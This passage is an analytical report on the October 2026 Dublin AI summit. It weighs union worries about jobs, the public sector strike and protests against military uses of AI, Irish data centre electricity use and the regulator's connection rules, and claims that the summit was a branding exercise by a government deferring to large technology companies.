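This promise covers only people who work for the state. The government can decide not to replace its own staff with software, but it has no such control over Meta or Covalen, and the Counter Summit's organisers represent technology workers in private companies. Even for public servants, "displacement" leaves some room for interpretation, because a department could avoid redundancies and still employ fewer people by not replacing those who leave.

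Five days earlier, his junior minister for AI, Niamh Smyth, had been less reassuring about the labour market as a whole. In The Irish Times' *‘AI Minister’ Niamh Smyth* (2026), she said that the technology would affect people because in various areas "it won’t take as many humans". Martin was talking about the public service, so the two statements do not contradict each other. A month after the summit, a government paper for a cabinet committee presented AI as a chance to improve services and waiting times, according to The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026). Reforms on that scale would probably change many public servants' work even if they all kept their jobs.

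Martin also pointed to the new forum on AI's effects in the workplace. It is unclear who will sit on it, what powers it will have, or whether it has met. A forum can bring unions and employers together, hear evidence and make recommendations. The CWU most wanted employers to have a duty to bargain, which the forum could not create by itself because it would require legislation.

The forum is separate from the cabinet's new AI committee, which Martin chairs and which covers regulation and the technology's impact (The Irish Times, *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee on regulation and impact*, 2026). The committee can prepare government decisions, so it may matter more to unions than the forum does.

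Others had already asked for a body to measure AI's effect on employment. The AI Advisory Council, a group of independent experts, wanted a watchdog to monitor job losses, according to The Journal's *Calls for Government to set up watchdog to monitor job losses*. The Oireachtas committee on AI later backed a National AI Observatory, an independent agency that would track the technology's effects and recommend responses, as a committee member explained in The Journal. An observatory could collect the figures needed to tell jobs lost to AI from jobs lost to over-hiring, which unions and employers at the forum would otherwise probably keep arguing about.

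## The protest and the strike picket outside the venue

Delegates arriving at the RDS on 14 October walked past what Carolan described as "a picket of striking public sector workers" and "a cluster of protesters". The strikers wanted more pay and would have stopped work that day even without the summit. The protesters came because of the summit, and their placards covered the environmental, social and military uses and effects of AI. Like the unions, they complained that the programme lacked critical voices.

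### The strike

More than 300,000 public sector workers went on strike for the day, and most schools, colleges and universities closed, according to The Irish Times' *Disruption to public services expected as more than 300,000 workers begin strike* (2026). The newspaper called it the biggest industrial action of its kind since 2009 in *What services will be affected by the public sector strike* (2026). SIPTU (2026) said more than 60,000 of its members were taking part.

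The strikers wanted higher wages to offset the rising cost of living. Talks had stalled in June, and the unions hoped to make Micheál Martin intervene, according to AP's *Irish public sector workers strike, leading to school closures* (2026). AP also reported that thousands of medical appointments had been cancelled because of the strike. Shortly before the strike, the unions turned down an invitation to talks from Jack Chambers, the minister responsible for public sector pay, according to Jess Casey's *Schools and hospitals to be hit* (2026). Alex Mark's *Ireland’s biggest strike in 20 years hits as AI summit opens* (2026), a short post on a financial news blog, put the government's offer at €1.2 billion.

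The Irish Congress of Trade Unions called the strike through its Public Services Committee, which covers 19 unions (World Socialist Web Site's *Hundreds of thousands in Ireland’s largest public sector strike since 2009* (2026) gives a hostile account of the union leadership's role). Five days later, the congress warned politicians in parliament about mishandling AI, but it kept the issue out of the pay dispute. Martin's promise that AI would not cause "displacement" in the public service concerned the workers on strike but did not address any of their demands.

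The government said in advance that the strike would not stop the summit, Paul Hosford reported in the Irish Examiner on 9 October (*Dublin AI summit ‘will not be affected by industrial action’*, 2026). According to Mark, the organisers' reason was that they were relying on external contractors. The summit went ahead, and Martin opened it but left after Henna Virkkunen's speech. Carolan guessed that domestic politics, which that day meant the strike, had called him away.

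Two unions had spent months trying to get into the summit, and trade unionists generally refuse to cross a picket line, so the picket's position matters a little. Carolan wrote that strikers were picketing public buildings, some "within earshot of the summit". If the picket that delegates passed was outside one of those buildings, the union representatives at the summit did not cross it.

### Who protested against the summit

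Six days before the summit, Lily Casey (2026) of the music magazine Hot Press named People Before Profit, Your Tech = Their Deaths, and Pals for Palestine Ireland among the groups that planned to protest. Mark confirms only that People Before Profit, a left-wing party with seats in the Dáil, was there.

The party had already protested at the RDS in November 2021, when its members chanted and held banners outside an annual data centre trade show and called for a halt to building, as Data Center Dynamics (2021) reported. That was a year before the release of ChatGPT, so the party opposed data centres before the current enthusiasm for AI.

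The other two groups became concerned with AI through the war in Gaza. Pals for Palestine had helped to organise a march in April against the erosion of Irish neutrality and against what the organisers called "US Israeli wars on Iran and Lebanon", according to Hot Press' *Anti-war protest to take place in Dublin next week* (2026). Jude Farrell, a former Google employee, started the newer group, Your Tech = Their Deaths, in about 2025. It aims to inform people about the part technology companies play in the war, particularly those with European bases in Ireland, and to persuade people to switch from services such as Gmail.

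Farrell described two of the group's campaigns to The Real News in July. One was against Dialog, a private conference associated with the investor Peter Thiel, which was due to meet at a hotel in County Wicklow in August. After several groups planned protests there, news broke that the event would not take place. The other was against a contract between Allied Irish Banks and Snyk, a software security company whose founders, Farrell said, had served in Israeli military intelligence. She said the bank had paused the contract but would not publicly promise to drop it. Each campaign had a single target, and the group could tell whether it had won. The summit, with dozens of corporate speakers and the prime minister as host, was much harder to stop.

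Neither Carolan nor Mark estimated how many people protested, and there is no reliable figure. Carolan's word "cluster" suggests a small crowd. The protest took place on a working Wednesday, and Mark mentions warnings of wind and rain. Carolan reported no arrests or disruption, but someone covering the conference from inside would have missed much of what happened at the gates. Delegates had to pass two layers of security and identity checks, so the protesters had little chance of getting in.

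A separate, rowdier protest took place a month later, during the EU leaders' meeting in November. That Palestine protest led to a confrontation with gardaí (Irish police) and a call for the public order unit, according to the student newspaper The University Times (*Gardaí Confrontation at Palestine Protest During EU Summit, Public Order Unit Called*, 2026). The newspaper also reported in November that the public sector strikes had been called off after a pay agreement.

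A slogan from October, which Mark quotes as "energy vampires and job robbers not welcome", has circulated without a clear origin. Mark attributes it to critics of data centres in general. Carolan photographed the protest signs and described their themes but did not mention the slogan, so its exact wording is uncertain. It does fit a protest that People Before Profit attended. "Energy vampires" refers to the electricity that data centres use, and "job robbers" to the fear of job losses that the Counter Summit had discussed the weekend before.

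### The objection to military uses of AI

Carolan noted the military placards but did not give the arguments behind them, and there is no published record of speeches. Farrell gave the fullest statement of the case from any of the three groups in a July interview with The Real News. She said she was "not anti-technology" and would fully support AI if people used it for science and medical research. She objected that technology companies were profiting from war and oppression, and that the Irish government welcomed them anyway.

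Farrell alleged that Microsoft had held "illegally surveilled Palestinian people's data in data centers on Irish land", and that others had then used the data to blackmail, track and murder Palestinians.

Much of this goes back to an investigation that The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published in August 2025. They reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping agency, had stored recordings of a vast number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. According to leaked documents, most of the Israeli military data on Azure's European servers was in the Netherlands and a smaller part was in Ireland. Sources from the unit told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to help prepare air strikes in Gaza and as material for blackmail in the West Bank.

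In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza, but conceded that it could not see what customers did with software on their own machines. After the August investigation it ordered another review, and on 25 September it cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft said the review had supported parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands, and that the company did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. Its president, Brad Smith, who gave the morning keynote in Dublin a year later, announced this to staff.

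Microsoft has accepted part of Farrell's account. It acted against a customer over surveillance, which it would be unlikely to do if the reporting were baseless. The evidence for the Irish part of the story is weaker, because it comes from the leaked documents, and Microsoft's statement mentioned only the Netherlands. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's Data Protection Commission to investigate in December 2025, but its complaint does not establish that the storage broke the law. The claim about killing comes from anonymous sources inside the unit, who were in a position to know, though outsiders cannot easily check what they said.

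This case is also mainly about storage. An army could keep phone recordings on rented servers without any AI, and people objected to that kind of business long before chatbots. AI makes the recordings more useful because software can transcribe and search millions of calls, far more than analysts could listen to. Farrell said that such recordings were also being used in new language models and voice recognition. The Guardian and its partners had reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200 was building a language model from intercepted Palestinian conversations, which gives some support to her claim about language models. She also said that US immigration enforcement was using the resulting technology, but she offered no evidence for this in the interview.

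Farrell said she had enjoyed working at Google when, in her view, it did not supply technology for warfare, and that she was "heartbroken" at the path it had taken since. Google and Amazon have a joint contract, signed in 2021 and worth about $1.2 billion, to provide the Israeli government with cloud services under the name Project Nimbus. One of the Counter Summit's guest speakers belongs to No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign that grew out of opposition to that contract.

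Google says Nimbus is for ordinary government work and is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that Google employees had worked to give Israel's military more access to the company's AI tools after the war began. That report is hard to reconcile with what Google's statement implies, but it doesn't show what the military did with the tools.

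The policy change that Farrell regretted came in February 2025, when Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the post explaining the new principles. The post argued that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on it, including for national security. According to Mark, Hassabis was the DeepMind co-founder who spoke of "early warning shots" in Dublin. A protester could reasonably have asked him why his warnings about AI's potential for harm no longer led to a ban on weapons work. Judging by the post, he would likely have answered that refusing such work would leave the field to less scrupulous governments. That is a serious argument, but it supports defending a democracy against an equal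 better than it supports the surveillance of people under occupation.

Other companies at the summit worked for the US military. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all had speakers in Dublin, and to Elon Musk's xAI.

Farrell's gravest accusation was against Anthropic, which she said Ireland had welcomed "with open arms" and which had gone on, she said, to murder more than 160 schoolgirls in Minab, Iran. An attack did hit a girls' school there on 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war on Iran, and killed many children. American newspapers reported that US forces were using Anthropic's model, Claude, in that campaign, but this alone doesn't show what part, if any, Claude played in the strike on the school. To support Farrell's claim, someone would have to show that Claude helped to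 select the school or failed to catch an error that it should have caught. Even then, "murder" would imply that the company intended the deaths.

Anthropic was also in open conflict with the Pentagon at the time. It had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI then made its own agreement to supply classified networks and said it contained similar limits. These restrictions would not satisfy Farrell. They still allow much military work, including analysis that helps people choose targets, and a limit on spying on Americans does not protect Palestinians or Iranians. But they show that a supplier can refuse some uses and be punished for it, which counts against her broader claim that those behind AI only want to stay billionaires or become trillionaires.

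### What the objection asks of Ireland

Someone could accept the documented facts and still think the protest had the wrong target. The summit was not an arms fair, and its website did not include defence among its examples of industries and services. Palantir, a data analysis company that Farrell attacked at length, was not among the companies Carolan listed before the event. The firms that attended sell the same general-purpose services to hospitals, banks and armies, and a government that refused to meet any company with a military customer would have very few large technology companies to invite.

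The protesters would presumably answer that this is exactly the problem, because a company's military business relies on the data centres and good reputation that its civilian business provides. Ireland is more involved with the data centres than most countries. It hosts many of them and, because Microsoft's European headquarters is there, takes the lead in supervising the company under EU data protection law. Ireland is also militarily neutral, so its government has some reason to care what foreign armies store on its territory.

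The official programme offered little opening for that discussion. It had a strand on trustworthy governance, but the EU's AI Act, the main law on the subject, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A panel could therefore have covered the whole Act without discussing the issues raised on the placards outside. Member states wanted that exemption, and Ireland could not have removed it by hosting the summit, but it could have invited someone to speak about it.

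Farrell wanted governments to replace the big American suppliers with open-source software, citing France as an example. That would reduce Ireland's dependence on companies she considers complicit, and it resembles what the Dublin Declaration says about sovereignty. But it would not keep AI out of war, since Mistral, a French company and one of the European firms at the summit, signed an agreement with France's armed forces ministry at the start of 2026.

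## The objection that the agenda left out the environment

Some of the placards outside the RDS were about the environment. In that morning's Irish Examiner, an opinion article by Aideen O'Dochartaigh (2026), *Environment a major blind spot in the AI Summit agenda*, criticised the summit for overlooking the subject. It linked the omission to European policy, arguing that the EU's concern for digital sovereignty is driving a massive expansion of AI.

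AI affects the environment mostly through data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models and other online services. Data centres use a lot of electricity, and some also need a lot of water for cooling.

Calling the environment a "blind spot" in the programme goes a little too far, because the summit's infrastructure theme included sustainable energy. The complaint is fairer about the programme's emphasis. The theme was titled "Building Europe's AI Capacity", so energy appeared as one of the things Europe needs to expand that capacity. A panel on it could discuss how to get clean power quickly without asking how many data centres a country should host or who should pay for the grid. No one from an environmental group had a speaking slot.

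### Digital sovereignty and the EU's target

In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The Cloud and AI Development Act, on which Ireland was leading talks among governments, is one of the main ways the Commission hopes to reach that goal.

The sovereignty argument is that European companies and governments cannot control their data and AI systems if the computers are outside Europe. This is a good reason to build data centres in Europe, but a weaker reason to build them in Ireland. The EU-wide target sets no national quotas, so the Commission could meet it with sites where the grid has more spare capacity and the electricity is cleaner. Irish data centres also belong largely to American companies, and building more American-owned ones would add computing capacity in Europe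 but do little to increase European control over data and AI systems.

Ireland's experience suggests a limit to how much cutting red tape can speed up building, because the grid was short of capacity and quicker paperwork would not have added any. Supporters of faster building often blame bureaucracy. The Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones FAQ*, for example, calls administrative red tape the main bottleneck and proposes zones where planning permission and utility connections would be ready before a developer arrives.

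### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015, according to figures the Central Statistics Office (CSO) published in July 2026. Urban households used 18%. The table gives the amounts in gigawatt hours (GWh). One GWh is a million kilowatt hours.

| Year | Data centres (GWh) | All other customers (GWh) | Data centres' share |
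|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | 23,360 | 5% |
| 2019 | 2,490 | 24,015 | 9% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 24,551 | 18% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 25,324 | 23% |

Data centres' electricity consumption grew about sixfold in ten years, while other customers' rose by 8%. Data centres account for more than three quarters of the growth in Irish electricity use over that period. Their growth has slowed from more than 30% a year in 2021 and 2022 to 10% in 2025, which is still five times the rate for other customers.

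These figures cover all data centres, which the CSO identifies partly by searching its records for the names of known operators. They do not separate AI from online storage, video or business software. Almost two thirds of the ten-year increase had happened by the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had only just come out, so AI cannot have caused most of it. An AI summit was still a sensible place to raise the subject, because the governments and companies there wanted to build much more capacity for AI.

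If data centres doubled their electricity use and all other use stayed flat, their share of the total would rise from 23% to about 37%. For every 100 units of electricity used in total, data centres' use would grow from 23 units to 46, which would also raise the total to 123. This is not a forecast, since other use is unlikely to stay flat.

EirGrid, which runs the national transmission grid, forecasts that data centres will use 14,600 GWh in 2034, almost twice the CSO's figure for 2025 and 31% of the total. This share is lower than 37% because EirGrid expects other customers to use more as well, as they would if more people drove electric cars and heated their homes with electricity. The lower percentage is little comfort to someone worried about the grid, which would have to supply both increases.

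The forecast may be too high. EirGrid had projected 9,400 GWh for 2025, and the CSO's figure for that year is 18% lower. Either data centres grew more slowly than EirGrid expected or the two bodies count differently.

### The rules for new connections

Ireland had a de facto moratorium on connecting new data centres to the grid until December 2025, when the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, announced a new policy. The policy applies only to data centres and replaces a 2021 direction from the regulator to the grid companies, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025).

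A new data centre must now provide power generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the maximum demand it has asked the grid to meet. The plant must sell into the wholesale market so that it helps the whole system when power is short. The data centre must also cover at least 80% of its annual demand with renewable electricity from additional projects in the Republic of Ireland. Projects that have had state support contracts do not count, the CRU explains in its summary, because a company could otherwise claim credit for a wind farm that the public had already paid for. Developers have six years to bring the renewable projects into operation. The grid companies must also consider whether the network has room for a data centre at each proposed site.

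O'Neill and Loughrey, in *Re-balancing the digital bargain*, call the policy a reset of the bargain between the digital economy and the electricity system. They describe the required plant as "dispatchable", meaning an operator can turn it on when needed. Wind and solar farms cannot do this by themselves, and batteries can do it for only a few hours. Data centres run day and night, so developers are likely to rely heavily on gas.

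The 80% rule is stricter than many corporate promises about green power, but it applies over a whole year. A data centre could meet it with surplus wind power in January and still run on gas through a calm week in July. The other 20% can come from any source, and much of the 80% can too for up to six years.

### Emissions and the court case

Timing is the main difficulty for the government's climate policy. Irish law provides for carbon budgets meant to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 51% between 2018 and 2030. If the six years run from the date of connection, a data centre that connected in 2027 would have until 2033 to complete its renewable supply, three years after the deadline. Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, told RTÉ that carbon emissions would fall from 2030, which would be too late to help meet the 2030 target.

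The Irish Examiner's *Growth of AI data centres a 'generated arms-race type narrative'* reports that Hannah Daly, professor of sustainable energy at University College Cork, told a parliamentary committee that the policy would raise emissions and put binding targets further out of reach, despite the 80% rule. Her conclusion is plausible for the next few years, but over a longer period it depends on whether developers build wind and solar farms that nobody would otherwise have built. If they use sites, planners' time and grid connections that other renewable projects needed, the country gains less renewable power than the rule implies.

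In April 2026 the High Court allowed Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and ClientEarth to challenge the energy regulator's data centre policy (The Irish Times, *Environmental groups granted leave to challenge data centre policy*, 2026). The three groups claim that the policy breaches Irish climate law by increasing emissions and making the country dependent on fossil fuels for a long time. ClientEarth's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026) adds a claim under European law and argues that the gas will be expensive as well as polluting.

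The hearing began on 17 November, a month after the summit (The Irish Times, *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy*, 2026). The regulator's lawyers denied any breach and said that its primary role was to protect the security of the electricity supply (The Irish Times, *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework*, 2026). That role explains why the regulator wanted generating plant that runs on demand, but it does not settle the case, because Irish climate law also requires public bodies to act consistently with the carbon budgets as far as practicable. The outcome may depend largely on how much that duty demands of a body whose main role is something else.

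A UN report on AI's environmental impact had called Ireland a "cautionary" tale. It described a small country with an "outsized data-centre load" and recommended careful siting and planning so that AI infrastructure does not grow faster than local power systems, according to the Irish Examiner's *Experts warn AI data centres could increase fossil fuel dependence in Ireland*. Darragh O'Brien, the minister for climate and energy, replied that the government was "managing" the issue, according to Vivienne Clarke's *Minister says government 'managing' AI growth after UN labels Ireland 'cautionary' tale*.

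The regulator's view is closer to the UN's than to the minister's. The CRU wants the state to lead the sector's development, with targets and a plan for where data centres should go, and has offered to help. Its rules set conditions for each applicant but not the number of data centres Ireland should have. An infrastructure panel at the summit could usefully have asked ministers what that number should be.

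### Household bills

According to research commissioned by Friends of the Earth Ireland and Beyond Fossil Fuels, a European campaign, the growth of data centres added an estimated €715 million to household electricity bills between 2015 and 2023. RTÉ, also citing research for Friends of the Earth, reported that the cost was about €90 a year per household in recent years. The €715 million averages about €40 a year per household over nine years and a little under two million homes, so the two figures are consistent only if the cost rose over time. It probably did, since most of the demand came late in the period.

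The researchers attribute this to data centres pushing up wholesale electricity prices. The most expensive power station needed at a given moment usually sets the price for all the others. When demand rises, a more expensive station may be needed, often one that burns gas, and then everyone pays more.

That mechanism is real, but the size of the effect depends on what would have happened without the data centres. If investors had built fewer power stations, for example, prices would not have been so much lower. Data centres also pay towards fixed network costs that other customers would otherwise have to cover. Opponents of data centres paid for the research behind the estimate, so a second estimate from a neutral body would be valuable, and the government had a chance to provide one.

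### The government's case for building more

The government published its own study on 2 June, a week after the campaigners'. The study, KPMG's *The value of data centres to Ireland* (2026), cost €100,000, and Burke used it to present data centres as a "strategic opportunity for the Irish economy".

The study's cautious estimate is that building and running data centres accounted for 19,500 jobs, €280 million in employment-related tax and €2.2 billion in gross value added, a measure of what an industry contributes to the economy, in 2024, according to a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The Department of Enterprise's *Minister Burke publishes report on the economic value of data centres* (2026) gave much larger headline figures of 875,000 jobs, more than €100 billion in gross value added and €14.6 billion in tax, all "anchored" by data centres.

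That would be nearly a third of all the jobs in Ireland. In her Irish Times column *Over 870,000 jobs created by data centres*, Una Mullally (2026) compared the claim to crediting traffic lights with every job that people drive to. She noted that Timmy Dooley, a junior minister, had spoken of only "tens of thousands of jobs" a few days earlier, when he launched a report for the industry's lobby group, Digital Infrastructure Ireland. An Irish Times editorial (2026) said the figures, which the finance minister, Simon Harris, had also been reciting, "deserve scrutiny".

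Mullally's comparison is fair, since many businesses would stop working without data centres, as they would without roads or water. But this is little evidence of the value of building one more, and many businesses could use a data centre in another country.

The campaigners also chose a figure to suit their case. Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Join our protest for a data centre moratorium* (2026) put direct employment at 3,300, or 0.1% of the workforce. Burke said about 40% of data centre employment was in direct jobs and 60% in construction. Applying that split to KPMG's figure of 19,500 jobs gives 7,800 direct jobs, more than twice the campaigners' figure. The construction jobs are real, but they last only while companies keep building.

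The government has a better argument about jobs and tax. KPMG warned that Ireland could lose up to 94,000 jobs and €1.6 billion a year in employment-related tax by 2030 if it limited data centres, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres 'help secure 94k Irish jobs'*. The consultants thought that foreign companies with European headquarters in Ireland were more likely to stay and invest if they could also build data centres there. Ministers have reason to take this risk seriously because a few American companies pay so much tax.

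The moratorium is a rough test of this warning. Employment in Irish information and communication technology kept growing until around the end of 2024, several years after restrictions on new connections began, so the restrictions did not drive the industry away, at least not quickly. However, companies with existing connection agreements continued to expand, and data centres' electricity use nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, so a complete halt could have a larger effect.

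KPMG's study contains much less about costs to households. Lynn Boylan, a Sinn Féin member of the European Parliament, obtained its terms of reference under freedom of information law. She says the terms required KPMG to examine the effect on electricity bills, and that the published study left this out. She accused Burke of either wasting public money or evading the truth.

Documents that Boylan obtained also showed many changes between the draft and the final version, including to a passage on how to address communities' concerns about electricity and water. Burke denied that his officials had tried to suppress anything and said there was "nothing underhanded" in the changes they had asked for, according to The Irish Times' *‘Nothing underhanded’ in department’s changes to data centre report, says Burke* (2026). Friends of the Earth Ireland said the revelations had "fatally undermined"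 the case for expansion. That is too strong, because clients often comment on drafts and the changes do not make the job figures false. But the Department had presented the study as independent, and the study does not cover bills, so the campaigners' estimate still has no official answer.

Supporters of data centres also have an environmental argument. Eamon Ryan, a former Green Party leader and environment minister, wrote in *The AI revolution is an opportunity for Ireland* (The Irish Times, 2025) that if the country could develop zero-emission data centres, it would have an industrial skill that the rest of the world needs. A data centre is also a large, reliable customer, which can help a developer to finance a wind farm. Ryan's argument depends on data centres reaching zero emissions, which the new rules don't require.

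### The march of 7 November

Just over three weeks after the summit, about 2,000 people marched through Dublin to demand a moratorium on new data centres. Bloomberg took that figure from RTÉ in *AI Backlash Spreads Across Europe With Data Center Protests* (2026). Conlon's *Thousands march in Dublin calling for a moratorium on data centres* (2026) gives the same number but adds little confirmation, because its text closely follows a statement from the organiser, Friends of the Earth Ireland. The Westmeath Examiner printed that statement under the group's name as *March in Dublin to demand immediate moratorium on new data centres* (2026).

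The Irish Times' *‘They are tearing communities apart’* (2026) called the march the first national protest against data centres in Dublin. Rising energy bills and a lack of transparency were recurring complaints. The organisers wanted community groups facing large developments to lead the march from the Garden of Remembrance to the Dáil. Members of one such group, Data Centre Awareness Kildare, had made banners for the day.

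The march was part of a Europe-wide day of action, with almost 100 protests in 16 countries, according to The Irish Times' *‘All the benefit is for Big Tech’* (2026). About 1,300 people gathered in Helsinki. Because the date was international, the march would probably have gone ahead without a summit in Dublin.

Mullally also wrote a column answering the claim that Irish concern about data centres is imported from America. The dates are evidence against this, since People Before Profit called for a halt to building data centres in 2021 and the regulator restricted their connections the same year. Data centres also use a much larger share of electricity in Ireland, where they used 21% in 2023, than in the United States, where the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put the figure at about 4.4%. Irish campaigners may well borrow slogans and tactics from abroad, but they had reasons at home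 to worry about their electricity bills.

The protest organisers asked for less than the end to data centres in Ireland that Lily Casey (2026) described in *Major protest to take place in Dublin*. Rosi Leonard, who leads the data centre campaign at Friends of the Earth Ireland, wanted the government to halt new data centres, put firm limits on the expansion of existing ones, and commission an independent assessment of the risks to energy and water systems. She said homes and essential services should have priority.

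The limits on existing sites may matter more than the moratorium. EirGrid's forecast of 14,600 GWh in 2034 includes only demand that data centres have already contracted for. A ban on new connections would not prevent any of that growth. To prevent it, the government would have to restrict companies that already have permission to use the power. Those companies would probably demand compensation or go to court, so ministers would find this much harder than refusing new applicants.

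## Liz Carolan's case that the summit was a branding exercise

After her analysis of the speaker list, Liz Carolan wrote a dispatch from the summit on 14 October that presented it as national branding. Her Irish Examiner column on 18 October was about the government's deference to large technology companies.

Carolan reports for Tech Policy Press and advises on technology and democracy. She founded Digital Action, which campaigns internationally for better standards in technology. She was already critical of the government's approach to AI before the summit. In *Why is Ireland's Government cheerleading for privately owned AI?*, published in May, she doubted that a new state training programme would convince people that the state was there to shape how AI changes the country. Her dispatch relies a good deal on tone, so it helps to know her view before reading it.

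### Inside the hall

Carolan found a friendly, professional gathering past the picket and the security checks. Officials mixed with technology executives and "a select handful of journalists" among robots, Meta's smart glasses, racks of quantum computing equipment and tote bags with company logos. Seats surrounded the stage, and the organisers had dimmed the lights and put smoke machines between very large screens.

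The morning began with a dance routine in the style of Riverdance, with live drumming, flashing lights and music by U2 and Stevie Nicks. Riverdance, an Irish dance show that started as the interval act when Dublin hosted the Eurovision Song Contest in 1994, is one of Ireland's most successful pieces of self-promotion. According to Carolan, the routine failed to move an audience made up mostly of middle-aged policy professionals in "muted suits and sensible footwear".

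In her opening address, Henna Virkkunen spoke about making Europe the "AI continent" and ended with "Digging", a poem by the Irish writer Seamus Heaney. Heaney compares his pen with the spades his father and grandfather used to dig potatoes and turf. Virkkunen concluded that every generation needs its tools and that AI will be this generation's. Carolan remarked that Virkkunen left out the darker side of how the poem treats labour, art and violence, including the line in which the pen sits "snug as a gun" in the poet's hand.

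The poem partly supports Virkkunen's reading, since it ends with the poet deciding to dig with his pen because he has no spade. But the poet still does the work himself, and a machine that can write is closer to a replacement for him than to a new kind of pen. A speaker's choice of poem is also weak evidence about a government's policy, and Virkkunen was speaking for the Commission.

Micheál Martin's early exit is also weak evidence that the summit was a branding exercise, because a prime minister might leave even a serious policy conference early on the day of a national strike.

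### Who called it branding

The dispatch's headline calls the summit "Ireland's Big AI Branding Bash", but Carolan is more careful in the text. She wrote that "multiple attendees" had told Tech Policy Press they "surmised" that the government's goal was mostly national branding, to make the world see Ireland as innovative. She did not name them, say how many there were or identify their employers, and "surmised" means that they were guessing at the government's motives.

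Carolan partly adopted the attendees' view. She wrote that the government would probably be happy to have "achieved its main goal", which assumes that the attendees had identified the goal correctly. But her dispatch contains no internal document or official's admission to support that assumption.

The claim hardly depends on anonymous sources, because ministers had said openly that they wanted the summit to promote Ireland to technology companies. It is more doubtful that the summit was mostly a branding exercise. The government also launched a cabinet subcommittee and a start-up incubator that day, and these could matter long after the summit. But it could have launched both without a summit, so they don't explain why it held one.

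Calling the summit a branding exercise is a fairly mild criticism. A country may reasonably spend money on its reputation if that brings in jobs, and the known cost was small for a state budget. The criticism is more serious if trying to appeal to technology companies also affects how Ireland regulates them.

### The golden handcuffs

Carolan (2026) wrote about the summit in an Irish Examiner column, *Who was the Government AI conference actually for?* The summary below the headline describes Ireland's strategy of attracting foreign direct investment as "a pair of golden handcuffs" and adds that this was evident in the government's "deference to Big Tech".

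Golden handcuffs are usually pay that makes a job too lucrative to leave, such as shares an employee forfeits by resigning. Applied to Ireland, the metaphor suggests that the country earns so much from multinationals that its government can't risk displeasing them. For that to be true, Ireland must depend on the companies' money, the companies must be able to withdraw it, and ministers must change their behaviour as a result. The summit must also be an example of that change.

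Ireland depends on a few US companies for much of its corporation tax. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the official budget watchdog, estimated that two companies paid about €11 billion in 2024, almost 40% of the €28.1 billion total, and that a third brought the share to 46% (The Irish Times, *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%*, 2026). The council did not name the companies, but RTÉ identified the first two as Apple and Microsoft and the third as the drug maker Eli Lilly. On 9 October, Carolan dated the 40% figure to "last year", which would be 2025, but the estimate is for 2024.

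Corporation tax made up 29% of the tax Ireland collected in 2024, after a sixfold rise in ten years, according to Kildare Nationalist's *Corporate tax set for further short-term boost, fiscal watchdog says*. Apple and Microsoft therefore paid about 11% of all Irish tax, not including the back taxes Apple owed.

The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Supporting items Fiscal Assessment Report November 2025* (2025) puts the underlying deficit, which excludes the corporation tax that the watchdog considers excess, at 1.9% of national income in 2024 and forecasts 3.8% for 2026. The measure of national income, known as GNI*, removes some of the distortion that multinationals cause in Irish statistics. Ireland's underlying deficit would exceed the EU's 3% limit in 2026.

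### Could the companies withdraw the money?

Tax receipts could fall. The Journal reported that the council called future technology profits "highly uncertain" and warned that Ireland might not always be a key part of technology companies' group structures. Carolan mentioned a fear that Ireland will become less attractive to American firms as valuable tax schemes run out by 2030.

However, much of this risk does not depend on whether the companies feel welcome. Tax receipts would fall if Apple sold fewer phones or if Congress changed American tax law, and the Irish government could not prevent either by deferring to the companies. The companies' bargaining power comes from the choices they control, such as where they hold their patents and software rights and where they put their next office.

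The council's warning was also about the public finances. It said the government was spending too much of its corporation tax revenue, and did not accuse the companies of buying influence. The state saved about 34% of this revenue between 2022 and 2025 but now plans to save much less, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Seamus Coffey of the council said that "an increasing proportion is spent immediately". Ireland's investment strategy brought in the money, but the state came to depend on it because of how it budgeted. The council's figures suggest that the state could reduce this dependence by saving more, without offending anyone.

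### Does dependence lead to deference?

The best-known example in Carolan's favour is the Apple tax case. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. The government fought the order in court alongside the company until they lost in 2024, so it plainly valued something more than the money. Ministers said they were defending the integrity of the tax system, and critics would say they were defending Ireland's appeal to multinationals. These explanations overlap, since a predictable tax system is part of that appeal.

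But in 2021 Ireland agreed to an international minimum tax of 15% for large companies, after defending its 12.5% rate for years. It held out for changes to the text before signing. Dependence on the companies seems to make Irish governments reluctant to act against them, though they still seem able to when other countries press hard enough.

The summit supports Carolan's case less than the standfirst suggests. Microsoft's president gave the morning keynote, which is what one would expect if companies' tax payments determined the programme. But Carolan's list of participants included OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not among the three big taxpayers, and omitted Apple, which is one of them. The government appears to have been trying to attract future investors at least as much as to reward current ones.

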